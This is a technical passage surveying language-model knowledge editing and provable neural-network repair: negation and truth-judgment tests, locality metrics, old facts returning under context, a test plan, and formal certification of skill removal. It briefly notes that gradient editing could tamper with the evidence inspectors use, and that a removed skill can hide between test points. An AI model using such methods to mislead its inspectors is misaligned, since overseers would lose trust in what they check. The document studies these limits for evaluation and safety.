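*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in six open models, which had to choose between two answers. The models were right on 92 to 97 percent of ordinary prompts, but on only 45 to 58 percent of negated ones, where guessing would give 50. One typical mistake was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right answer at least 95 percent of the time, but attention in the later layers then favoured the familiar answer. Blocking that attention raised Llama-3.1's accuracy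 on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent.

An editor can therefore learn more from the size of the shift than from the word the model prints. If "is not" cuts the lead of "English" over "French" by about as much as it cuts the lead of the right answer for an unedited fact, the edit has probably not worsened the model's handling of negation. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it, so an edit that makes "English" almost certain may fail the negation test for that reason alone. For a fair comparison, the editor should choose unedited facts that the model is equally sure of.

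Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the new answer after "not" in only 4 to 8 percent of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 2 to 15 percent. These low figures are weak evidence that the edits respected the negation. On a looser measure, whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, MEMIT on Llama scored 80.3 percent on the negated questions. If the model had both accepted the new fact and understood "not", it should have preferred the old answer. It seems that the model usually printed some third answer while still ranking the new one above the old.

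### Asking whether the new statement is true

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 93.4 percent of the edited CounterFact sentences with the new answer, but it scored 37.3 percent for calling the matching statements true. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 98.2 percent on the completions and 64.6 percent on the statements. Editing the Llama model with AlphaEdit instead raised the score on the statements to 76.5 percent.

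These scores leave out every statement that the model labeled true both before and after the edit. Suppose an unedited model labels 20 of 100 new statements true and 80 false. After the edits, it still labels those 20 true, along with 30 of the other 80. The edited model labels half of all the statements true, but its score is 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent. The score is a reasonable measure of what the edits changed, but it understates how often the edited model labels the new facts true.

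The prompt also told the model to act as a strict fact-checker, and Yang and colleagues found that even a short instruction weakens an edit. In their tests on another model, such an instruction lowered MEMIT's score by about 6 points, so it probably explains only a small part of the 56-point gap, and most of the gap seems real. A model that completes the sentence with "English" and then calls the completed sentence false will give users different answers depending on how they ask.

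### Checking what stayed the same

The usual locality tests have a different flaw. They often look for a reference answer that the model didn't give even before it was edited. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 supposedly unrelated questions from ZsRE. Judged by another model, only about 33 percent of the dataset's reference answers agreed with Llama's. For CounterFact, the figure was 51 percent. On the remaining questions, a test that looks for the reference answer can't show whether an edit preserved the model's own answer.

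With teacher forcing, the model still got 37.6 percent of the answer tokens right on the ZsRE questions where it disagreed with the reference answer, compared with 40.6 percent where it agreed. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", a model can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the person in the question.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities for the next token before and after the edit. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

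$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p^*(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ and $p^*(v)$ is the edited model's. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose that after "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is", the original model gives "French" 0.80, "German" 0.10 and "English" 0.10. After the Darrieux edit, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The usual CounterFact test sees no damage, because "French" still beats "English". The divergence is

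$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.12$$

A divergence of 0.12 means little to most people, so Liu and colleagues also count how many of the $k$ most likely tokens are the same before and after the repair. With $k = 1$, this measures how often the most likely token stays the same.

The test of the measures used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits in one batch and varied $\lambda$, the weight on old knowledge, around its usual value of 15,000.

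| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: old answer beats new | CounterFact: same first choice | ZsRE: correct tokens with teacher forcing | ZsRE: same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

At the usual setting, the edits changed the model's first choice on more than half of the unrelated ZsRE questions, while the old measure rose. On CounterFact, the old measure barely changed across a 10,000-fold range of $\lambda$. AlphaEdit and MEMIT also scored about the same on it, at 87.2 and 87.7 percent. But AlphaEdit, which was designed to protect old facts, preserved the first choice less often than MEMIT did, on 71.2 percent of CounterFact questions and 32.6 percent of ZsRE questions.

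The new measures also have flaws. They use only the token straight after the question, so they count a change from "French" to "The" as damage even if the reply continues "The mother tongue of Léon Blum was French". They also miss an edit that spoils only the end of a long reply. They track $\lambda$ more closely than the older measures do, but this is not very surprising, since $\lambda$ controls how far the edit may change the layer's outputs, while the older measures are based on whether an answer is correct. The new measures are most useful for choosing which replies to read in full.

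### When the old answer comes back

An edit can pass on the edited question, its rephrasings and the unrelated questions, and still fail when something earlier in the conversation brings the old fact to mind. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put three kinds of text in front of edited questions: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question about the old fact. For Darrieux, the question would be "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?". The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct then printed the old answer:

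| Text in front of the question | AlphaEdit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the old answer | 72.5% | 55.0% | 52.8% |
| Old answer repeated | 68.2% | 61.7% | 40.2% |
| Question about the old fact | 34.5% | 38.4% | 37.2% |

Without the added text, all three methods made the new answer more probable than the old one every time.

These rates are much higher than someone editing an ordinary fact should expect, because Xie and colleagues kept only facts for which the old answer had returned in an earlier trial. In that trial, they edited the model with ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, and then tried the added texts. The experiment shows that the old answer can return after a seemingly successful edit, but not how often this happens.

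They traced the return of the old answer partly to attention heads in the later layers, which bring information about it to the end of the prompt. In a model edited with ROME, switching off the most active of these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent, but raised that of the new answer only from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. If the edit makes the new answer more probable than "French" without removing "French" from the model, a little extra support from the conversation may be enough to make the old answer more probable again.

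A simpler explanation could account for some of the effect. Three sentences about the French language make the word "French" more likely in almost any context. An editor can check for this by putting the same text before a question about someone whose mother tongue is English. If the model answers "French" there too, the text caused the error, not the edit.

### A test plan for the Darrieux edit

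An editor who has changed Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English could test the result in this order:

1. *Save the original model's behaviour.* Before editing, run every question below and keep the full replies and the next-token probabilities. Otherwise the editor may blame the edit for old faults, such as trouble with "not".
2. *Ask for her mother tongue and let the model finish.* Ask with and without an instruction in front, never supply part of the answer, and read the whole reply. An edit like GRACE's may vanish when the instruction appears. Other edits may produce "English" and then repeat or contradict it.
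3. *Rephrase the question.* Use real paraphrases as well as CounterFact's irrelevant opening sentences. If the new answer disappears, the model has learned to complete one sentence.
4. *Add "not", then ask whether the new statement is true.* Ask the same about a native English speaker whom the model already knew. If the model does clearly worse on Darrieux, the edit has probably tied her name to a word.
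5. *Ask for consequences.* The model should say that her mother tongue is a Germanic language, and should give English as the mother tongue of the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de…*. Wrong answers mean that the new fact is cut off from the rest of what the model knows.
6. *Look for side effects.* Compare next-token probabilities before and after on her profession, on Léon Blum and other French speakers, and on several hundred unrelated questions. Then read the replies that changed most. The pattern shows whether the edit has leaked into other facts about her, into facts about similar people, or everywhere.
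7. *Try to bring "French" back.* Use the three kinds of text from Xie and colleagues, with the English speaker from step 4 as a control. If only Darrieux's answer reverts, the edit has hidden the old fact without removing it. Further training on other people's true mother tongues, similar to the retraining test that Guo and colleagues used for athletes, is a harsher version of this step.
8. *Test general ability and longer writing.* Short answers can look fine in a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph, as Suresh and Hariharan found with AlphaEdit.
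9. *Repeat the plan after later edits.* A correction that worked in March may be gone by June if the developers have made a thousand others since.

The editor should also set aside some questions for each step until the edit is final. If they keep adjusting the edit until it passes a fixed list, passing no longer shows how the model will do on other questions.

The number of questions limits what a perfect score can show. A model that fails on 1 percent of rephrasings has a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent, chance of passing 300 chosen at random. So 300 passes in a row are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but only for rephrasings drawn in the same way. They are much weaker evidence about a rephrasing that someone has searched for to make the model say "French".

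## Proving that a repair holds for every input in a region

For some small networks, researchers can calculate a repair and prove that it holds for every input in a region, such as all images within a fixed distance of one photograph.

### Turning a repair into a linear program

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within one region the same neurons are on, so the output follows a straight line or a flat plane. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their method with a tiny network that, for inputs between 0 and 2, computes

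$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The output falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. Suppose that $y$ has to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. That range contains infinitely many inputs, but the output follows one straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5, and a straight line stays within the limits if both its ends do. Only the outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 matter. If the editor changes the weight on $x$ in the first neuron from 1 to $1+\Delta$, these three outputs become

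$$-0.5-0.5\Delta,\qquad -1-\Delta,\qquad -1-1.5\Delta$$

Only $\Delta=-0.2$ puts them all within the limits, at −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. Because every condition is linear in $\Delta$, a linear program can find the smallest set of weight changes that meets thousands of such conditions in a larger network.

Some changes break this scheme because they move the borders between regions. If the weight on $x$ in the second neuron goes from 1 to 2, the neuron switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, and the conditions are no longer linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the repaired copy computes the values. The borders then stay fixed, and the output depends linearly on the changes to any one layer of the repaired copy. However, this doubles the number of weights and can make the output jump. With the weight of 2, for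 example, the second neuron's value would jump from 0 to 1 at $x=1$.

For a finite list of inputs, the method either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that corrects them all or proves that no change to that layer of the two-copy network can correct them all. The guarantee is useful because it shows that the change is minimal or that a repair is impossible; anyone could check the corrected answers by running the network. ROME also minimises a disturbance at one layer, but it constrains that layer's output, not the model's final answer.

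To repair a whole region, the method needs a piecewise-linear network and a list of all its linear pieces in that region. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute this list only along lines and two-dimensional planes. One of their networks, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, has five inputs, so they repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. This took 21 seconds. They report that an earlier method had repaired only three individual inputs after running for days.

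### Patching only the faulty region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that changing even one weight can alter a network's output on inputs far from the fault. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network $f$ alone and adds a patch:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p(x)+K g(x)-K\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p(x)+K g(x)-K\big)$$

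Here $p$ is a linear correction, $g$ is 1 inside the faulty region and drops to 0 a short way outside it, and $K$ is at least as large as the maximum absolute value of $p$. If $p$ is −0.9 and $K$ is 1, the patch adds $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$ inside the region. Where $g$ is 0, both ReLU terms are zero, so the patch adds nothing.

Fu and Li state theorems that the patch always exists, corrects the entire faulty region, leaves regions that don't touch it unchanged, and never makes a correct neighbouring region incorrect. They also state that the patch keeps the largest change in output as small as possible.

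Fu and Li's worked example of REASSURE contains an error. The network's output must lie between 0 and 2, but at the input (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The patch subtracts half the sum of the two inputs, which lowers the output to 1.7. But at (0.2, 0.4), in the same region, the patch lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which is outside the permitted range. This is probably a slip, since the linear program that Fu and Li describe would rule out that patch. More seriously, Tao and Thakur report in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024) that later work showed REASSURE to be neither sound nor complete, so it can return a wrong repair or miss one that exists.

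The experiments still show that local patches can have few side effects. Fu and Li repaired 87 faulty regions of an aircraft network that has about 3,000 weights. The repairs added about 66 weights per region, and none of the 79 correct regions they checked became incorrect. They also corrected 50 photographs in an image network with about 60 million weights. They attached the patch near the end of that network, so their claim that it is local applies to the features computed there, not to the images.

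### Larger networks

Tao and Thakur's method doesn't need a list of linear pieces. It uses bound propagation, but with the new weights still unknown. If an input $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the editor hasn't yet chosen its weight $w$, any number $u$ that satisfies

$$u \ge 0.4w \quad\text{and}\quad u \ge 0.6w$$

is a safe upper limit on $wx$. Both conditions are linear in $w$. The method carries limits like this through the rest of the network, and a linear program then picks the smallest change that keeps the final limits within the specification. To keep everything linear, it changes the weights of only one layer, plus the constants that later layers add. The limits can be looser than necessary, so the method may miss a smaller repair, or miss one altogether.

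On 423 problems from a 2022 verification competition, each with one violated property, it found a proved repair every time and never took more than 45 seconds. The better of two alternatives solved 185. The table compares several of the largest proved repairs, with accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after:

| Work | What the proof covers | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | The right class for 752 listed photographs | 727,626 weights | 93.6% → 88.3% |
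| Sotoudeh and Thakur | The right digit at every point on 100 lines, each from a clear image to a foggy one | 88,010 weights | 96.5% → 94.1% |
| Tao and Thakur (2024) | The right class for 50 foggy photographs and every image within one brightness step of them | 51.9 million weights | 28.9% → 28.2% |
| Tao and Thakur (2024) | The right sentiment for 66 sentences, with each coordinate of the input shifted by up to 0.0001 | 12-layer BERT | 84.1% → 83.5% |
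| Tao and Thakur (2025) | Limits on gradients for 200 listed sentences | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.9% → 88.1% |

In the BERT experiment, a verifier had already proved 60 of the 66 sentences safe before the edit. The repair therefore added six.

A proof also doesn't guarantee that a repair generalises well. For the foggy digits, one version of ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on new foggy images by 60 percentage points, compared with 43 for the proved repair in the table, and reduced accuracy on clear images only slightly more. But another version, with different settings, ended up with accuracy close to chance, and the linear program has no such settings to get wrong. On the 752 photographs, fine-tuning lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 to 15 points, compared with 5 for the proved repair.

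The last row of the table comes from *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), which involves the largest model but a much weaker kind of claim. Tao and Thakur constrained the model's gradients, which some researchers use to measure how much each word contributed to an answer, so that these measures matched those of a bigger model. The proof covers 200 sentences but none of the inputs between them. The edit could also mislead an inspector, because it directly adjusts the evidence that people would use to judge the model's reasoning. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that someone could use the method to tamper with a network's interpretation.

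*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trains patches with a verifier in the loop and reports repairing all 1,000 faulty images in 54 minutes, but training can reach its limit before the proof is complete. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies bound propagation to unfair treatment of individuals. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) do not offer proof, partly because formal methods often struggle with larger networks. They instead estimate which neurons contribute most to a fault and search for better weights for those neurons.

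### Repairing one counterexample at a time

Many methods find a provable repair by trial and error. They correct the network on the known faulty inputs, use a verifier to search for another input that violates the specification, add it to the list, and repeat. If the verifier proves that no violations remain, the repair is complete. An editor who keeps adding failed rephrasings of the Darrieux question to an edit follows the same loop, but has no verifier to prove that no failures remain.

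The loop may never end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, give an example with a single adjustable number $\theta$. The model computes $\theta - x$, and the result must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1. The smallest value that works is $\theta = 1$. Starting from 0, suppose the verifier returns the counterexample 1/6. The repair raises $\theta$ to 1/6, which is just enough. The verifier then returns 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, following the formula

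$$x_N = \frac12 - \frac{1}{N+2}$$

Each answer is a counterexample, but $\theta$ never even reaches 1/2. A verifier that always returned the worst violation would have returned $x=1$ first, and one repair would have been enough.

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always finishes for linear models and single neurons if the verifier returns the worst violation and the specification has a suitably simple form. A worst violation can then always be found at a corner of the input region, which has finitely many corners. For neural networks with an unlimited range of inputs, they found cases in which the loop runs forever. They could not determine whether it always finishes in the most common case, a neural network with a limited range of inputs.

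In practice, the loop of repair and verification usually ends. In the experiments, verifiers that returned the first violation they found were usually faster on the larger networks, even though they often needed more rounds. The main risk is that an editor can't tell whether a long-running repair is nearly finished or will never finish.

### Certifying that one skill is gone and another remains

All these methods search for new weights. Uddin and colleagues instead start with an edit that someone has already chosen, such as switching off a few neurons, and try to prove what the edited model will do.

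Their networks have two skills, each with its own output, and a positive output means that the skill is active. In the simplest network, skill A should respond when the first input is above 0.5 and skill B when the second input is above 0.5. If $g$ is the edited network and $R_A$ is a region where skill A used to be active, removal means that

$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } R_A$$

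To prove that an edit preserves skill B, we must show that $g_B$ is still positive throughout a region where B should be active, and still zero or negative throughout a region where B should be inactive. An edit that made B active all the time would meet the first condition but fail the second.

To prove removal, Uddin and colleagues convert every weight to an exact fraction and use an SMT solver to check whether the skill remains on any input in $R_A$. Computers round numbers slightly when they run a network, so the researchers prove many of the claims with a small margin to spare.

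A binary search finds the certified radius. Each query enlarges the region by a distance $\varepsilon$ on every side and checks whether the repair still holds for every input in it. The search repeatedly halves the interval that contains the radius, so locating a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes at most 12 queries.

Proofs are harder for a transformer because its inputs are words. Trying every sequence of tokens takes too long, so Uddin and colleagues let each position hold any mixture of the token vectors. These mixtures include all the real tokens and many inputs that no text could produce. A proof for all mixtures therefore covers every real sequence, but the solver may fail to prove a claim that holds for every real sequence because some impossible mixture violates it.

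Standard transformers also use exponentials and division, which the solver can't express exactly in this form, so Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation for these. It never certifies a false claim, but the radius it proves may be smaller than the true one.

| Network | Tool | Radius for removing A | Radius for preserving B (before the edit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 neurons | SMT solver | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 (0.0996) |
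| Three inputs, two hidden layers | SMT solver | at least 0.5 | 0.0742 (0.0938) |
| Simplified transformer, 8 units wide | SMT solver | 0.0156 | 0.0125 (0.0344) |
| Standard transformer, two layers, 64 units wide | Bound propagation | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The radius of 0.0996 in the first row is almost as large as possible. The region for skill B starts at 0.6 and the skill's rule changes at 0.5, so a correct network can't have a radius above 0.1.

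In the simplified transformer, skill A depended on one attention head and three MLP neurons. Switching off only the attention heads or only the MLP left skill A working. Removing the whole circuit left skill B giving the right answers but reduced its radius by almost two thirds, so smaller disturbances can now break it. An ordinary before-and-after test could easily miss this side effect.

For the standard transformer, Uddin and colleagues also searched for disturbances that would break each claim. They found some that broke the preservation claim at 0.05 and 0.1, and one that broke the removal claim at 0.03. The true removal radius is therefore between 0.0091 and 0.03. They could not find a separate group of heads and neurons for skill A in this model, so they blocked attention at particular positions instead. The proof covers the effect of that block and does not require an explanation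 of the skill.

Removal can also leave some of the old computation in place. Uddin and colleagues used the solver to calculate the most that skill A's output could change when only the input it is supposed to ignore changes. In a network whose skills shared neurons, an edit passed the proof of removal and the output stayed below zero everywhere, but this maximum change only fell from 63 to 10, so the output still depended on that input. In a network with separate skills, the maximum change fell from 22 to less than 0.001.

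### Why passing tests cannot prove removal

Uddin and colleagues proved that no finite, deterministic test of a network's behaviour can certify removal. In such a test, the tester sees only the network's outputs, not its weights, and asks a finite number of questions. The test is deterministic if the same answers always lead to the same next question and the same verdict.

The proof hides a surviving piece of the skill between the test points. Suppose that the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and that the tester checks 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three neurons can produce a bump centred at 0.55, with a half-width of 0.04 and a slope of 100:

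$$b(x) = 100\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.51) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.55) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.59)\big]$$

The bump is zero up to 0.51, rises to 4 at 0.55, and is zero again from 0.59 onwards. Let the original network's output for skill A be $5 + b(x) - 2$. This is at least 3 everywhere, so the skill is active throughout. The 5 comes from the neurons that an editor would identify as the circuit. Switching them off leaves $b(x) - 2$:

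| Input | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output after the edit | −2 | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

All eleven tests give −2, well below zero, but the skill survives in a bump between 0.53 and 0.57, which is 4 percent of the range. Spacing the tests more closely doesn't solve the problem, because a narrower bump can still fit between them. The bump can also leave skill B untouched, so even a formal proof that B is preserved would not reveal it.

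Random tests do better against a wide bump. The chance that 100 random inputs all miss it is $0.96^{100}$, or about 1.7 percent. But if the bump's half-width is 0.0004, with a slope of 10,000 to keep the same height, the skill survives on only 0.04 percent of the range, and the chance of missing it rises to $0.9996^{100}$, or about 96 percent.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either. If a deterministic procedure approves a properly edited network, we can add a bump to that network that is zero at every point the procedure tested, producing a second network in which the skill survives. The procedure starts with the same test on both networks and gets the same result, so it chooses the same second test, and so on until it approves the second network too. A deterministic procedure can avoid this mistake only by never approving a properly edited network.

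The theorem does not cover testers who both choose questions at random and adapt to the answers. They could still miss a bump, but the argument about repeating the same questions does not apply to them. The theorem also does not cover anyone who can inspect the weights, as the SMT solver does.

Even partial knowledge of the weights can make the tests conclusive. If someone can prove that the output never changes faster than 40 per unit of input, then eleven readings of −2 prove removal, because no input is more than 0.05 from a test and the output can rise by at most 2 over that distance. This works well with one input, but the disturbance in the standard transformer has 448 coordinates, and a grid with eleven values for each would need about $10^{466}$ tests.

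The theorem is also about continuous inputs, whereas a language model's users send text. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so in principle a tester could try them all. Uddin and colleagues checked all 625 input sequences of a small transformer that does addition. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ texts of just ten tokens.

### Failures that nobody planted

A hidden bump can arise by accident, without an adversary. Uddin and colleagues trained 160 small networks in the ordinary way, with four or five inputs each, and edited every network to remove skill A. Three of the edited networks passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B, but in each the solver found an input on which skill A survived.

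In each network, two million random inputs all missed the surviving regions, so with 95 percent confidence those regions make up less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space. A user who sends ordinary inputs would almost never meet such a failure, though an attacker who searches for one might. Another 160 networks with two or three inputs had no such failures, but three cases are too few to show that the problem grows with the number of inputs or to estimate how common it is in language models.

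### Ablation against steering

The same tools can compare steering with ablation, which switches neurons off. Uddin and colleagues steer by adding a vector, scaled by a dose, to the neurons' inputs. If the vector lowers the inputs of only the neurons in skill A's circuit, a large enough dose keeps all those neurons at zero, which gives the same result as ablation.

Smaller doses can behave strangely. Uddin and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose inputs are always 1, 2 and 3. With a dose of $s$, the output for skill A is

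$$-1 + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-s) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3-s)$$

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for skill A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A dose of 1 removes the skill and a dose of 2 brings it back, because the stronger dose also silences a neuron that was lowering the output. An editor who finds a dose that works therefore can't assume that a higher one is safer. A higher dose can't bring the skill back if every neuron in the circuit raises the skill's output.

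Researchers often steer with the difference between average activations, which usually changes many neurons. If skill B depends on any of them, its output at a given input shifts in proportion to the dose until some neuron switches on or off. For example, if B's output is 3 and each unit of dose lowers it by 0.25, a dose of 12 brings the output to zero and breaks the skill, unless a neuron switches first.

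In the two-input network with separate skills, ablation left B's certified radius at 0.0996. Steering with the difference of averages cut it to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16. Higher doses broke the skill. In the simplified transformer, no dose of steering removed A while preserving B.

But steering limited to A's circuit worked as well as ablation in the small networks, so the advantage came from knowing which neurons to leave alone. This is a clear case of an explanation helping a repair, but it depends on the two skills using separate neurons. The theorem that guarantees no side effects covers only networks with one hidden layer, and ablation did reduce B's radius in the deeper networks.

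### How far the proofs reach

The exact method is practical only for very small models. The solver may have to consider each neuron both on and off, so 30 neurons can give about a billion combinations. The solver took 230 seconds to prove a claim about a one-layer transformer 8 units wide with six input tokens. When Uddin and colleagues widened the model to 12 units, the same query did not finish within their five-minute limit.

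Bound propagation has worked on transformers of up to two layers and a width of 64 units. With the usual proportions, a transformer of that size has about 100,000 weights in its layers. Llama-3-8B is 64 times as wide, with 16 times as many layers and about 80,000 times as many weights. Commercial models can be much larger still. Tao and Thakur's repairs work on bigger networks, but their guarantees cover only slight changes to a few dozen chosen images or sentences. The bounds that bound propagation calculates also tend to get looser with every layer.

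The certified regions are also much smaller than the distance between two words. In the standard transformer, replacing one token with another moves the input by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius of 0.0091. A proof of the Darrieux edit with a radius this small would not cover even one rephrasing.

Finally, Uddin and colleagues chose skills with exact definitions, such as detecting whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, or adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division. Most harmful abilities have no exact definition.
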